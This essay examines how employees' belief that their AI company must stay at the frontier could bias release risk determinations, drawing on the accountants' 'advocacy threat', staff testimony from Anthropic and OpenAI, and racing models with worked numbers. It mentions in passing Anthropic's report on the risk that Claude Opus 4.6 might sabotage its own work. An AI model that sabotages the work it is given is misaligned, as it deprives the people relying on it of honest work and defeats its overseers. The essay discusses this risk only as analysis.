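# "Better Us Than Them": How Belief in an AI Company's Mission Could Bias Its Safety Judgments

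## Risk determinations and the advocacy threat

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. Before they release a new model, some of their employees judge whether it could help cause a catastrophe and whether the company's precautions are good enough. Many people at safety-focused developers also believe in what can be called the mission rationale, or "better us than them": their own company should stay at the frontier because a less careful rival would otherwise lead. This belief gives them a reason to hope that the model passes, which may or may not affect how they judge it.

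Suppose a company plans to release a model in three weeks. A small team has spent a month testing whether the model could help someone with ordinary scientific training make a biological weapon, and the results are mixed. The model does better than hired specialists on written questions about laboratory work, but in a practical trial, volunteers who used it did only slightly better than volunteers with a search engine, and the trial was too small to settle much. The employee who writes up the finding has not been told what to write, and could accept the current safeguards or ask for two more months of testing. She thinks a rival she considers careless will have a similarly capable model by then, and that a delay would give it the lead.

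### What a risk determination is and who makes it

Her company will have a safety framework, a published policy for assessing catastrophic risks and deciding whether to train or release a model. One example is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, a voluntary policy from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It covers harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That version dates from April 2025, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that a new one was on the way.

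Frameworks of this kind use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that, once reached, call for stronger safeguards or further analysis. For known types of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic sets the threshold at a model that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI has two levels. A model at the High level significantly increases existing risks, and the company must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level brings an unprecedented kind of threat, and safeguards must be in place during development.

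A risk determination is a formal finding about whether a model has crossed a danger threshold or whether its safeguards are adequate, and a decision to proceed rests on it. Test scores inform the finding but don't settle it. OpenAI sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a threshold, but the determination also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". There is good reason for this latitude, since a badly built test can overstate or understate a model's danger, but it means the finding depends partly on someone's judgment.

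Sometimes more evidence resolves the doubt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, records that the company first thought its model Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, ran further evaluations, and then concluded that it did. Other cases remain uncertain. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments alone, the company published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. That case comes close to the kind of borderline determination the employee in the story faces, where competent assessors with the same evidence could reasonably disagree.

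At both Anthropic and OpenAI, employees draft the risk assessment, executives make the decision, and directors mostly oversee the process. At Anthropic, in-house experts assess the risks and draft the report, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, must approve. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, normally receive the report afterwards, but Anthropic asks for their explicit approval when the case for proceeding relies heavily on the risks that rivals' models pose. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the chief executive or a delegate, who can decide without the group if necessary. The leadership appoints the group's members for a year at a time. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier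 AI risk* (2026) describes the same bodies and adds a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The people above the assessor see the evidence largely as she and her colleagues have arranged it, and they may share her view of the rival.

### Five threats to objectivity

Accountants face a similar difficulty because a client or employer pays them while other people rely on their conclusions. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes a code of ethics that professional bodies around the world adopt. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) reproduces it for its members in *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026). Objectivity is one of the Code's five fundamental principles: accountants must not let bias, conflicts of interest or undue influence compromise their professional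 judgment. Paragraph 120.6 A3 sorts threats to the principles into five categories. The right-hand column below illustrates how each could apply to an AI company and is not part of the Code.

| Threat | The danger under the Code | How it might look in an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest inappropriately influences the accountant's judgment or behaviour | An assessor's shares will rise if the model comes out on time |
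| Self-review | The accountant does not properly evaluate earlier work, their own or a colleague's, on which they now rely | The engineer who built a safeguard rates how well it works |
| Advocacy | The accountant promotes a client's or employer's position so far that objectivity suffers | An assessor committed to the company's case for staying ahead reads unclear results in its favour |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the accountant too sympathetic to a client or employer, or too accepting of its work | An assessor waves through results from a team she has sat beside for years |
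| Intimidation | Actual or perceived pressure deters the accountant from acting objectively | An assessor expects to lose her post if she holds up the release |

The third row depends on the exact definition of an advocacy threat, which is the threat that an accountant will promote the position of a client or employing organisation "to the point that the accountant's objectivity is compromised". The position must belong to the client or employer, and the accountant's support for it must go far enough to impair their judgment.

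Henk Heymans, head of quality at the South African arm of the audit firm RSM, finds the advocacy threat the hardest of the five to explain to new entrants, so he uses an example. A client repairs something it owns and records the cost as an expense. The tax authority queries this, and the client asks an accountant to help argue its case. The accountant studies the tax law, honestly concludes that the client was right, and writes an opinion saying so. The same accountant then audits the client's financial statements and has to judge whether the repair should have counted as an asset under accounting rules, which differ from the tax rules. Heymans would go as far as to say that nobody can be fully objective again after openly supporting a position. This is a practitioner's opinion, and he offers no data for it. His example also partly involves self-review, because the auditor has an earlier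 opinion of their own to protect.

The Code also requires independence for audits and other assurance work, in which an accountant gives outsiders a conclusion to rely on. This independence has two parts. Independence of mind means reaching a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgment. Independence in appearance means avoiding facts and circumstances so significant that "a reasonable and informed third party" would probably conclude that the accountant's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had suffered. An auditor whose sister runs the client's finance department may have independence of mind but lacks independence in appearance, so outsiders would be right to want a different auditor.

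The third party is imaginary. Accountants ask themselves whether this person would be likely to reach the same conclusions after weighing all the relevant facts that the accountants know or could reasonably be expected to know. The person need not be an accountant, but must be impartial and know enough to evaluate the conclusions. The employee in the story would ask whether a competent specialist who had all the employee's test results, and no opinion on which company ought to lead, would sign the same finding.

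That check is useful in a clear case. It is weaker in a borderline one, because such a specialist could by definition sign either finding, and a slight lean towards release would not show in any single determination. The check is more useful when applied to the assessor's reasoning. The specialist could ask, for example, whether the assessor would have dismissed the small practical trial so readily if its result had been worrying and the results of the written questions had been reassuring.

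### Why advocacy and not self-interest

An assessor can be biased toward releasing her company's product even when she has nothing personal to gain. She might own no shares, earn a salary that does not depend on the release, and have a university job waiting whenever she wants it. She would still want the release if her reason was what a careless rival might do to everybody else. A company could therefore remove financial stakes and the fear of dismissal from its safety staff and still have this source of bias.

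Her belief also fits the other half of the definition, because her employer holds the same position. Anthropic, for example, argues publicly in its policy that if one developer paused for safety while others continued without strong protections, the world could end up less safe, with the developers with the weakest protections setting the pace.

A strong wish to see one's cause succeed differs in practice from a financial interest, though the Code's self-interest category, which covers "a financial or other interest", could be read to include both. People can sell shares and companies can change how they pay, but nobody can put aside a conviction for the length of an assessment. Rules about interests also tend to miss convictions. Anthropic's minimum conflict-of-interest conditions for outside reviewers of its risk reports exclude people with a financial stake in the company or close personal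 relationships with its staff. Those conditions address self-interest and, in part, familiarity, so a reviewer who was sure that Anthropic had to stay ahead would satisfy them.

Unlike the employee in the example, real employees rarely face only one threat. Under the Code, a single circumstance can create more than one, and someone who holds shares, likes her colleagues and believes in the mission is exposed to several at once. An outsider may be unable to tell which of them influenced her.

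Good motives do not remove the threat either. Under the definition, the threat depends on the effect on a person's objectivity, whatever their reason for supporting the position. Heymans's accountant was honest throughout. ACCA also warns accountants about both conscious and unconscious bias, including confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that supports an existing belief, and groupthink, in which a group reaches a decision without critical reasoning. Generous people are as prone to these as greedy people. Psychologists use the term motivated reasoning for the broader tendency to weigh evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing.

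Sincerity might even make matters worse. An assessor with a large shareholding knows how it looks and can declare it, but one who sees a prompt release as the responsible course may not realize she has anything to declare. If she thinks a careless rival in the lead could end in catastrophe, she also has a stronger reason to want the release than any bonus could give her.

She may be right about the rival, and if so, the company has a serious reason to weigh when it decides whether to release. But whether the model can help a novice make a weapon depends on the model and its safeguards, not on which company leads. The advocacy threat here is an argument about the release decision influencing the finding about what the model can do.

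Accountants sometimes face a milder form of this when they think following a rule would work against the public interest. The Code encourages them to consult a professional or regulatory body, so that someone else hears the argument before they act on it. Model assessors have fewer places to seek such advice. Anthropic notes that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for outside review of reports like its own.

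### How far the comparison goes

The Code binds accountants and places no duty on AI companies. Under paragraph 200.5 A2, accountants may promote their employer's position while furthering its legitimate goals, provided that they say nothing false or misleading, and doing so "usually would not create an advocacy threat". The Code's own example of an advocacy threat for an employed accountant, the opportunity to manipulate information in a prospectus to obtain favourable financing, is much cruder than anything in the story. By this standard, an employee may defend the company's strategy at a conference. The problem arises when the same person judges the evidence on which the next step in that strategy depends.

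The Code would not require her to be independent either, since it requires that only for assurance work in public practice. An in-house assessor is like an employed accountant, who must be objective but need not be independent. But an outside auditor usually checks the employed accountant's work, and AI companies have few equivalents. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that most outside assessments of AI systems rely on public information and publicly available products, and argue that third parties are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework". They want outside auditors to have access to confidential material, and a cooling-off period for people who move between the industry and auditing. Until such auditors exist, the in-house finding is often the main one the public gets, so the assessor does part of an auditor's job while employed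 by the company she is assessing.

Another difference is that Heymans's accountant can consult detailed accounting standards to see whether a repair counts as an asset, while model assessors have no agreed standard of that kind. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ widely on what good risk assessment looks like. The lack of a standard leaves more room for bias and makes it harder to show that any particular finding was biased.

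Under the Code, a threat is a condition that accountants must assess, and its presence proves nothing about them. They ask whether the threat is at an acceptable level, meaning one at which a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that they are complying with the principles. If it is not, they must remove the cause, apply safeguards or step aside. Many threats are acceptable, and monitoring by a professional body or a working complaints system can support that conclusion. Calling the mission rationale an advocacy threat therefore means that a company should find out how strongly the rationale influences the people who judge its models. Showing that it has ever changed a determination would take separate evidence.

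## The belief and the people who hold it

The mission rationale is older than the safety frameworks. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI that December, and the email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against the company. The argument depends on the claims that AI will arrive whatever any one group does and that it matters who develops it first. Later statements by OpenAI and Anthropic added reasons for staying close to the front, and sometimes conditions under which they would stop competing.

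### The OpenAI Charter

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have a real effect on what artificial general intelligence (AGI) does to society, because advocating good policy and safety would not be enough. AGI here means, roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

The Charter also contained a promise that limited this ambition. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, the company would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but it said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years.

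Under the Charter, OpenAI should stay ahead of careless rivals but give way to a careful one. This is more demanding than "better us than them", because it allows for a rival that might be good enough. It also leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival meets the conditions. Suppose a rival is a year from AGI and publishes detailed safety plans. OpenAI's leaders must decide whether the rival is value-aligned, whether its safety work is serious, and whether it really is that close. Leaders who had come to distrust the rival could answer no to any of these questions in good faith, and could keep competing for as long as they distrusted it without breaking the Charter's promise.

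Some years later, OpenAI still cited the clause as a reason to trust the company. *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists it, along with a cap on shareholder returns, among the arrangements meant to align OpenAI's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI also gave a different reason for working at the frontier, saying that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

By 2026 the status of the promise was less certain. In April, Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI's new statement of principles left it out, and took this to mean that the company would no longer step aside. The Charter, which contains the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in June. Altman had written on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer is to share the technology broadly so that nobody holds the ring. This seems to go against the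 mission rationale, since it rejects the idea that one trustworthy company should end up in control. But it gives a company no reason to fall behind, because a company can only share a technology widely if it has it.

### Anthropic's bet

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company said research was a major reason it existed. It argued that many of the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. One such method is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to criticise and revise its own answers against written principles. Researchers with only small models might therefore be unable to see those problems or test those methods.

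Anthropic acknowledged that this argument has a drawback, because research done for safety might speed up the release of dangerous technology, and said it must make every effort to avoid that. But too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. The company compromised by using the first version of Claude, trained in spring 2022, for safety research instead of releasing it, and then beginning to release Claude publicly once the gap between it and other companies' released models had narrowed.

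*Core Views* also had an exit condition. If AI safety techniques turned out to be unable to prevent catastrophe, Anthropic's task would be to gather evidence of this and sound the alarm, so that the world's institutions could act to stop dangerous systems from being built. Anthropic would judge for itself whether the condition had been met, as OpenAI would under its clause.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a newer account in October 2026. A draft AI bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress had leaked, and Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, had published a list of nine complaints, in effect asking what kind of company Anthropic was. The complaints included $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and Anthropic's decision to remove from the RSP its promise to slow down or stop on its own when it could not give enough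 assurance about risk. Amodei answered at length on X, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reprinted the reply with his own comments in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

Amodei said that a good part of the growth Calvin complained of followed from a theory the company had held for years, which he calls the "race to the top". In this theory, a careful company raises the bar for the whole industry by showing that it is possible to build the technology responsibly. He said the forces behind this are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier", and called that a lesson he had learned repeatedly.

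*Core Views* mainly explained why Anthropic needed advanced models in its own laboratories, which a company can have without selling them. Influencing rivals is harder without customers, revenue and a product that others feel they have to match. On Amodei's account, much of what looks like ordinary commercial ambition therefore also serves safety. This position is coherent, but it makes it harder for anyone inside the company to tell which purpose a given decision serves.

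Amodei also offered evidence that Anthropic would make sacrifices for its principles. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei's list included support for California's AI safety law SB 53, strict filters on biological questions, the delayed release of the Mythos model, a refusal to sell to companies based in China and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz agrees that these were substantial sacrifices, though he thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of them. The sacrifices are evidence against the cynical view that the mission rationale is only a cover for commerce, but they show less about whether the rationale biases judgment, because someone can make real sacrifices for a cause and still read mixed evidence in its favour.

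### Leading, or being close enough

People who agree that their company should stay at the frontier may mean different things. In the strong form of the belief, the company must lead, because whoever is in front will decide how the most dangerous systems get built. In the weak form, it must stay close enough to the leader to have models good enough for useful safety research, and enough standing that rivals and governments pay attention to it. A company four months behind the leader would have failed by the first standard but could be doing well by the second.

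The strong form appears most bluntly in Calvin's complaint that Anthropic commented, after the White House accord of September 2026, that "you can't do safety from second place". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe the accord as a set of voluntary safety commitments that Anthropic and five other companies signed. Calvin's list of complaints, as Mowshowitz reproduces it, does not name the person who made the comment or give its context, so it is weaker evidence of what Anthropic believes than Amodei's signed reply. Amodei agreed that this item and two others "could have been handled better".

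Remarks about winning can also refer to a country. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic CEO warns AI needs safeguards after Trump meeting*, Amodei told reporters after the White House meeting that "we can win safely if we do this right", referring to the United States. An employee might care a lot that an American company leads but not much about which one. A delay that let another American company go first would then give her less reason for fear than it would give someone who believes Anthropic itself should lead.

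In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), a critic writing as CA23 infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead to research how to keep AI under control. It would then build much more powerful systems and use them for a "pivotal act", a drastic step that would end the danger from everyone else's AI. Anthropic has not described its strategy in these words, and its behaviour may reflect less planning than CA23 infers. But the reconstruction shows why someone might think second place worthless, since the plan depends on having a lead. CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month.

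Some of the arguments that CA23 lists in Anthropic's favour don't depend on it being in the lead. These include the arguments that commercial success helps a company influence policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. A strong company in second or third place could plausibly do both. Defenders of Anthropic can therefore support its presence at the frontier while rejecting the idea that it must be first.

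Amodei's reply falls between the two forms. Several companies can be "at the frontier" together, so he did not commit to being first. But "hugely more effective" is a matter of degree, and he did not say how close to the front is close enough. If nobody knows how far behind a company can fall before its influence starts to fade, the cautious way to protect that influence is to stay as far forward as possible, so someone who holds the weak form may end up acting as if they held the strong one.

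An employee who could ask for two more months of testing would weigh the delay differently under the two forms of the belief. If the company must be first, the delay may remove its reason for existing. If it must only be close enough, the delay is an inconvenience, and she can ask for more tests without feeling that she has failed the mission. To gauge the advocacy threat among its assessors, a company should therefore ask them how far behind it could fall before they thought it had failed, because asking only whether they believe in the mission would not tell it much.

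### Testimony from inside Anthropic

Leaders at both companies have argued in public for being at the frontier, but a stated strategy does not show what the staff think. The most detailed account of the belief among staff comes from Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training AI to use computers, later led an internal research infrastructure team, and left around the end of August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh 2026), first published on 26 November and updated on 1 December, he writes that Anthropic began from a sincere premise that the world would be better off if the people building AGI understood its risks and were willing to make sacrifices to avoid them. He joined largely because he believed the company selected for altruistic people.

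He worries that believing Anthropic is likelier than its competitors to do good gives people an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromising on safety principles to stay there. He was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that risked falling behind. Zarkesh says the company's position shifted in stages. At first Anthropic was unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Then it aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually it came to see pushing AI towards improving itself as desirable. This history fits poorly with Amodei's statement that the strategy has always been the race to the top, although both could be partly right if the theory stayed the same while the company kept changing its view of how far forward it had to be. The caution in *Core Views* about speeding up dangerous releases, and the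 decision to hold back the first Claude, support Zarkesh's account of the middle stage.

Zarkesh also suggests a reason why the belief may be hard to correct from inside. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it does not trust others to lead. This gives it an incentive to keep thinking badly of them, because a more charitable view of OpenAI, for example, would weaken its own case for speed. He thinks the same thing happens to individuals. People whose identity rests on altruism find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may be doing harm, and thinking better of competitors makes that possibility harder to dismiss. This matters for promises like the one in the OpenAI Charter to give way to a careful rival, because a company with a reason to think no rival is careful will never conclude that the promise applies.

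Zarkesh includes himself in this, saying he did not see the full extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left. Admitting that is harder than accusing others of bias, and it makes the letter more credible as a report of how the belief feels from inside. But it is one person's account in hindsight. In the three months after he resigned, he had hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media, some of whom will have had their own views to pass on. He may have become less biased, or he may have moved from one group with shared assumptions to another. He worked in research and infrastructure and did not judge whether models were safe, so his account is better evidence about the surrounding culture than about any risk determination. He also credits Anthropic for steps that required some sacrifice, including bringing in outside evaluators and delaying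 its next large training run.

*Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) goes back further, to between October 2022 and May 2023. Over lunch, someone says they are all there because they worry about "x-risk", or existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or its future. A teammate answers that some of them just think the technology is cool and want to build things with it. There is an awkward pause and the subject changes. Even at a company of a few dozen people, then, not everyone had joined for the mission, though someone could openly assume that everyone had.

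Vendrov came to doubt the strategy. As he understood it, Anthropic was pursuing dull uses such as automated customer support to earn revenue, which would help it raise money to train bigger models and do more research. He felt intuitively that this work did not address what mattered. But he could not win any of the arguments with his colleagues, and he concluded at the time that he needed better arguments and stronger evidence. That can be a healthy response to clever colleagues who may be right. It also put the burden of proof on him, even though nobody silenced him and he found the leadership very responsive to criticism. He warns that he was in a junior role, that he is reconstructing conversations from memory, and that he remembers emotionally intense moments best.

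### What can be said about how many

People who join a company also leave some record of their views. Joe Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, where he led a team that studied whether advanced AI would come soon and be dangerous. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he announced that he would help design Claude's character. His move shows that long study of the dangers does not always keep people away from a frontier developer. By itself it does not show that he thinks Anthropic must lead, since someone can join a company to improve one part of its work while doubting the whole. He spoke only for himself, but he showed the post to the communications staff at both organisations before publishing it. That is an ordinary courtesy, but people who have just joined a company may be more careful in public than people who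 have left, because they have to work with their new employer.

Staff members' fear of AI is easier to document than their belief in the mission rationale. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, he wrote that the people who build AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). His former colleague Evan Hubinger, who had stayed, replied that he and others did worry about this, and himself put the chance above 10% within the next decade. In these remarks, neither gave "better us than them" as the reason people keep building AI despite the danger, though it is an obvious candidate. Someone might equally stay to do safety research that would be worth doing at any company, or because they think one person's departure would change nothing.

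People who resign also don't always reject the mission rationale. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, left in February 2026 with a letter that described the world as "in peril". Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics" and found only hints of internal tension in it. The letter does not argue against the race to the top, so it doesn't show that Sharma rejects that idea.

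Staff surveys could provide better evidence than anecdotes if they asked the right question. Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, cites a figure of 58% for the share of Anthropic staff who expect Claude to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2027. That is a forecast about the model, and an employee could expect the discovery and still think Anthropic should slow down, or doubt it and still want Anthropic to lead. A more useful survey would ask staff how much worse they expect things to go if a rival leads, and would separate the answers of people who assess risk from everyone else's.

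The claim that "many" people at these companies hold the belief therefore rests on testimony, which is incomplete in predictable ways. Executives and people who resign have reason to speak publicly, to defend a strategy or explain a decision. Those who stay with mixed feelings are less likely to write essays about it, and Zarkesh notes that few people leave Anthropic. The accounts agree well enough to make it likely that the belief is common there, but they don't establish whether a tenth of the staff hold it or nine tenths, or which form of it is most common.

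For a risk determination, though, the average employee's beliefs matter less than those of the few people who write and approve it. At Anthropic one of them is Amodei, who has said that the company's good influence depends heavily on its being at the frontier.

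## The argument for staying at the frontier, worked through with numbers

Amodei's claim that a careful company does more good at the frontier is part of a longer argument. Written out in full, the mission rationale needs four premises:

- Somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not this company takes part.
- This company is safer than whoever would take its place.
- Its presence does not speed everyone up, or make everyone less careful, by enough to cancel that advantage.
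- It will act on its care when doing so is expensive.

The argument fails if any one of these premises is badly wrong. A company that could prevent dangerous AI by refusing to build it should refuse, and a company no safer than its rivals does the world no good by beating them. Anthropic itself raised the worry about speed in 2023. Nobody can fully check in advance the premise that a company will make sacrifices for safety, because it shows what it will give up only when it has something to lose.

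Most of the premises are also matters of degree. "Safer" could mean slightly safer or ten times safer, and a company might speed up its rivals a little or a lot. Numbers help show how strongly each premise must hold for the argument to work.

### Staying compared with quitting

The figures that follow are illustrative and describe no real company. Suppose that if the careful company quits, the chance that AI causes a catastrophe is 10%. If the company stays, it has a 40% chance of leading, and the risk under its lead is 6%. Otherwise a rival leads, and the risk is 10%. The total risk if it stays is

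0.4 × 6% + 0.6 × 10% = 8.4%.

Staying therefore removes 1.6 percentage points of risk, which is a great deal when the harm is a catastrophe.

So far the example has assumed that the company's presence changes only who might lead. But a strong competitor can also make the others hurry, attract investment to the whole industry and train people who later work for its rivals. If these effects raise every risk in the example by the same proportion, staying stops being better once the 8.4% reaches 10%, an increase of about 19% (10 / 8.4 ≈ 1.19). One of the main claims in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is that racing makes an actor's opponents more likely to race as well. If so, the company uses up some of that 19% margin by joining the race.

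The company's own risk may not stay at 6% either. If commercial pressure pushes it up to 8%, the total rises to 9.2% and the allowance for speeding everyone up shrinks from 19% to about 9%. At 10% there is no advantage left. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were losing the race were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The game was simplified, with no safety staff and no public to answer to, so the result is weak evidence about any particular company. But it suggests that a company's conduct while it is ahead may be a poor guide to its conduct when it is behind, which in the example is 60% of the time.

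The calculation also sets no upper limit on how dangerous the company itself may be. Suppose its own risk is 15% and its rivals' is 20%. Staying gives a total of 18% rather than 20%, so the argument still favours staying and building a technology with a 15% chance of catastrophe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) includes a similar warning that government officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

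Defenders can fairly object that the example leaves out the race to the top. Suppose the company's presence improves its rivals' practices enough to cut their risk from 10% to 9%. The total risk is then 7.8%. Even if the company never led, the risk would be 9%, which is still better than quitting. Under these assumptions, close to half of the benefit comes from taking part, whether or not the company leads, which supports the weak form of the belief.

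### One release at a time

An employee who could ask for two more months of testing is usually helping to decide about one model, not about quitting, and the figures for that decision are much smaller.

Go back to the original numbers and suppose that the delay cuts the company's chance of leading from 40% to 38%. The total risk becomes

0.38 × 6% + 0.62 × 10% = 8.48%.

The delay adds 0.08 percentage points of risk by lowering the company's chance of leading. Releasing now is therefore justified only if skipping the tests adds less than 0.08 points. The two months of testing would offset the risk from delay if they lowered the company's own risk from 6% to about 5.8%.

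The case for existing at the frontier was worth 1.6 points, twenty times the 0.08 points for a prompt release. A good case for existing at the frontier is therefore not enough to justify each release. Someone who defends a prompt release by describing what would happen if the company disappeared is using the larger figure when the smaller one applies.

Both figures depend heavily on the rivals' risk. This table varies only that risk, keeping the company's own risk at 6% and its chance of leading at 40%.

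| Rivals' risk (and the total if the company quits) | Total if the company stays | Rise in all risks that would cancel the benefit | Cost of a delay that cuts the chance of leading to 38% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 6.6% | about 6% | 0.02 points |
| 10% | 8.4% | about 19% | 0.08 points |
| 20% | 14.4% | about 39% | 0.28 points |

An assessor who thinks the risk from rivals is 20% will estimate fourteen times as much harm from the same delay as a colleague who thinks it is 7%, even if they agree about all the test results. So Zarkesh's remark that Anthropic has an incentive to think badly of its competitors matters a great deal to the calculation.

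A reasonable reply is that delays add up. Ten of them at two points each would cut the chance of leading to 20%, raise the total risk to 9.2% and remove half the benefit of staying. A company that always found one more test to run would end up with little influence. But the company would also have run ten more rounds of testing, and it has to count those as well. Each point of lost chance adds the same 0.04 percentage points of risk, no matter how many delays came before.

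The loss from some delays could be far more than two points, for instance if investors would abandon the company after a single missed launch. Anyone who believes that should say so and give reasons specific to that delay. The loss may also be smaller than it looks. If half the lost chance of leading went to another company that was just as careful, the loss would be 0.04 points instead of 0.08.

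### What the racing models add

The worked example assumes the rivals' behavior is fixed. Real companies watch each other and adjust, so several researchers have built models of how a race might unfold.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early model of an AI race, has several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model draws each team's capability at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and each team picks a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety level s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a team, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who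 wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If all of them choose the same safety level, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least as large as en.

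When μ and e both equal 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams, 67% with three, and 80% with five. If the two teams halve their enmity, the risk falls to zero. If they stay hostile but learn each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival has to drop precautions to stay ahead.

Two of these results bear on the mission rationale. First, a new entrant raises the risk under most conditions, although extra teams can lower it when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. Second, a team that feels no hostility but believes its rival takes fewer precautions also has more to gain from winning, so sincere worry about a careless rival pushes a team in the same direction as enmity. However, the teams in the model differ only in capability and none is especially careful, so the model cannot show whether an especially careful team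 would do more good than harm by entering.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reached a related result in a model where firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts them towards speed. Once the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

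*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds time to the analysis. Three labs go through a "takeoff", the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower lab usually knows more when it reaches each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any one lab wipes out the stakes of all three, and a lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize.

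In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that holds them to the pace that is best for them jointly, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. Most of the difference comes from each lab's wish to win the prize. Under the common rule, the labs accept another month's delay if it cuts the accumulated hazard by 0.25%. A racing lab requires a cut of 8.3%, of which 7.5 points come from wanting to win and 0.5 from ignoring the danger to the other two labs. Gan took the 75% as an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he presents the numbers as illustrations. When he starts from 25% instead, the common rule brings the chance down to about 4%.

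Gan also modeled one lab slowing down alone. When it cuts its capability research almost to nothing, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That 18-point drop is only 27% of what the common rule achieves, which supports the claim that restraint by one company cannot solve the problem. But it still lowers the risk, and the rivals do not respond by speeding up. Under other assumptions about the size of the prize, they would speed up in response to a small amount of restraint.

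None of this refutes the claim that a lone pause could leave the world less safe. Gan's model treats all labs as equally careful, so safety doesn't suffer when one loses the lead to another, but the mission rationale depends on the opposite being true. The model is more useful for measuring how much danger a company removes by slowing its own work.

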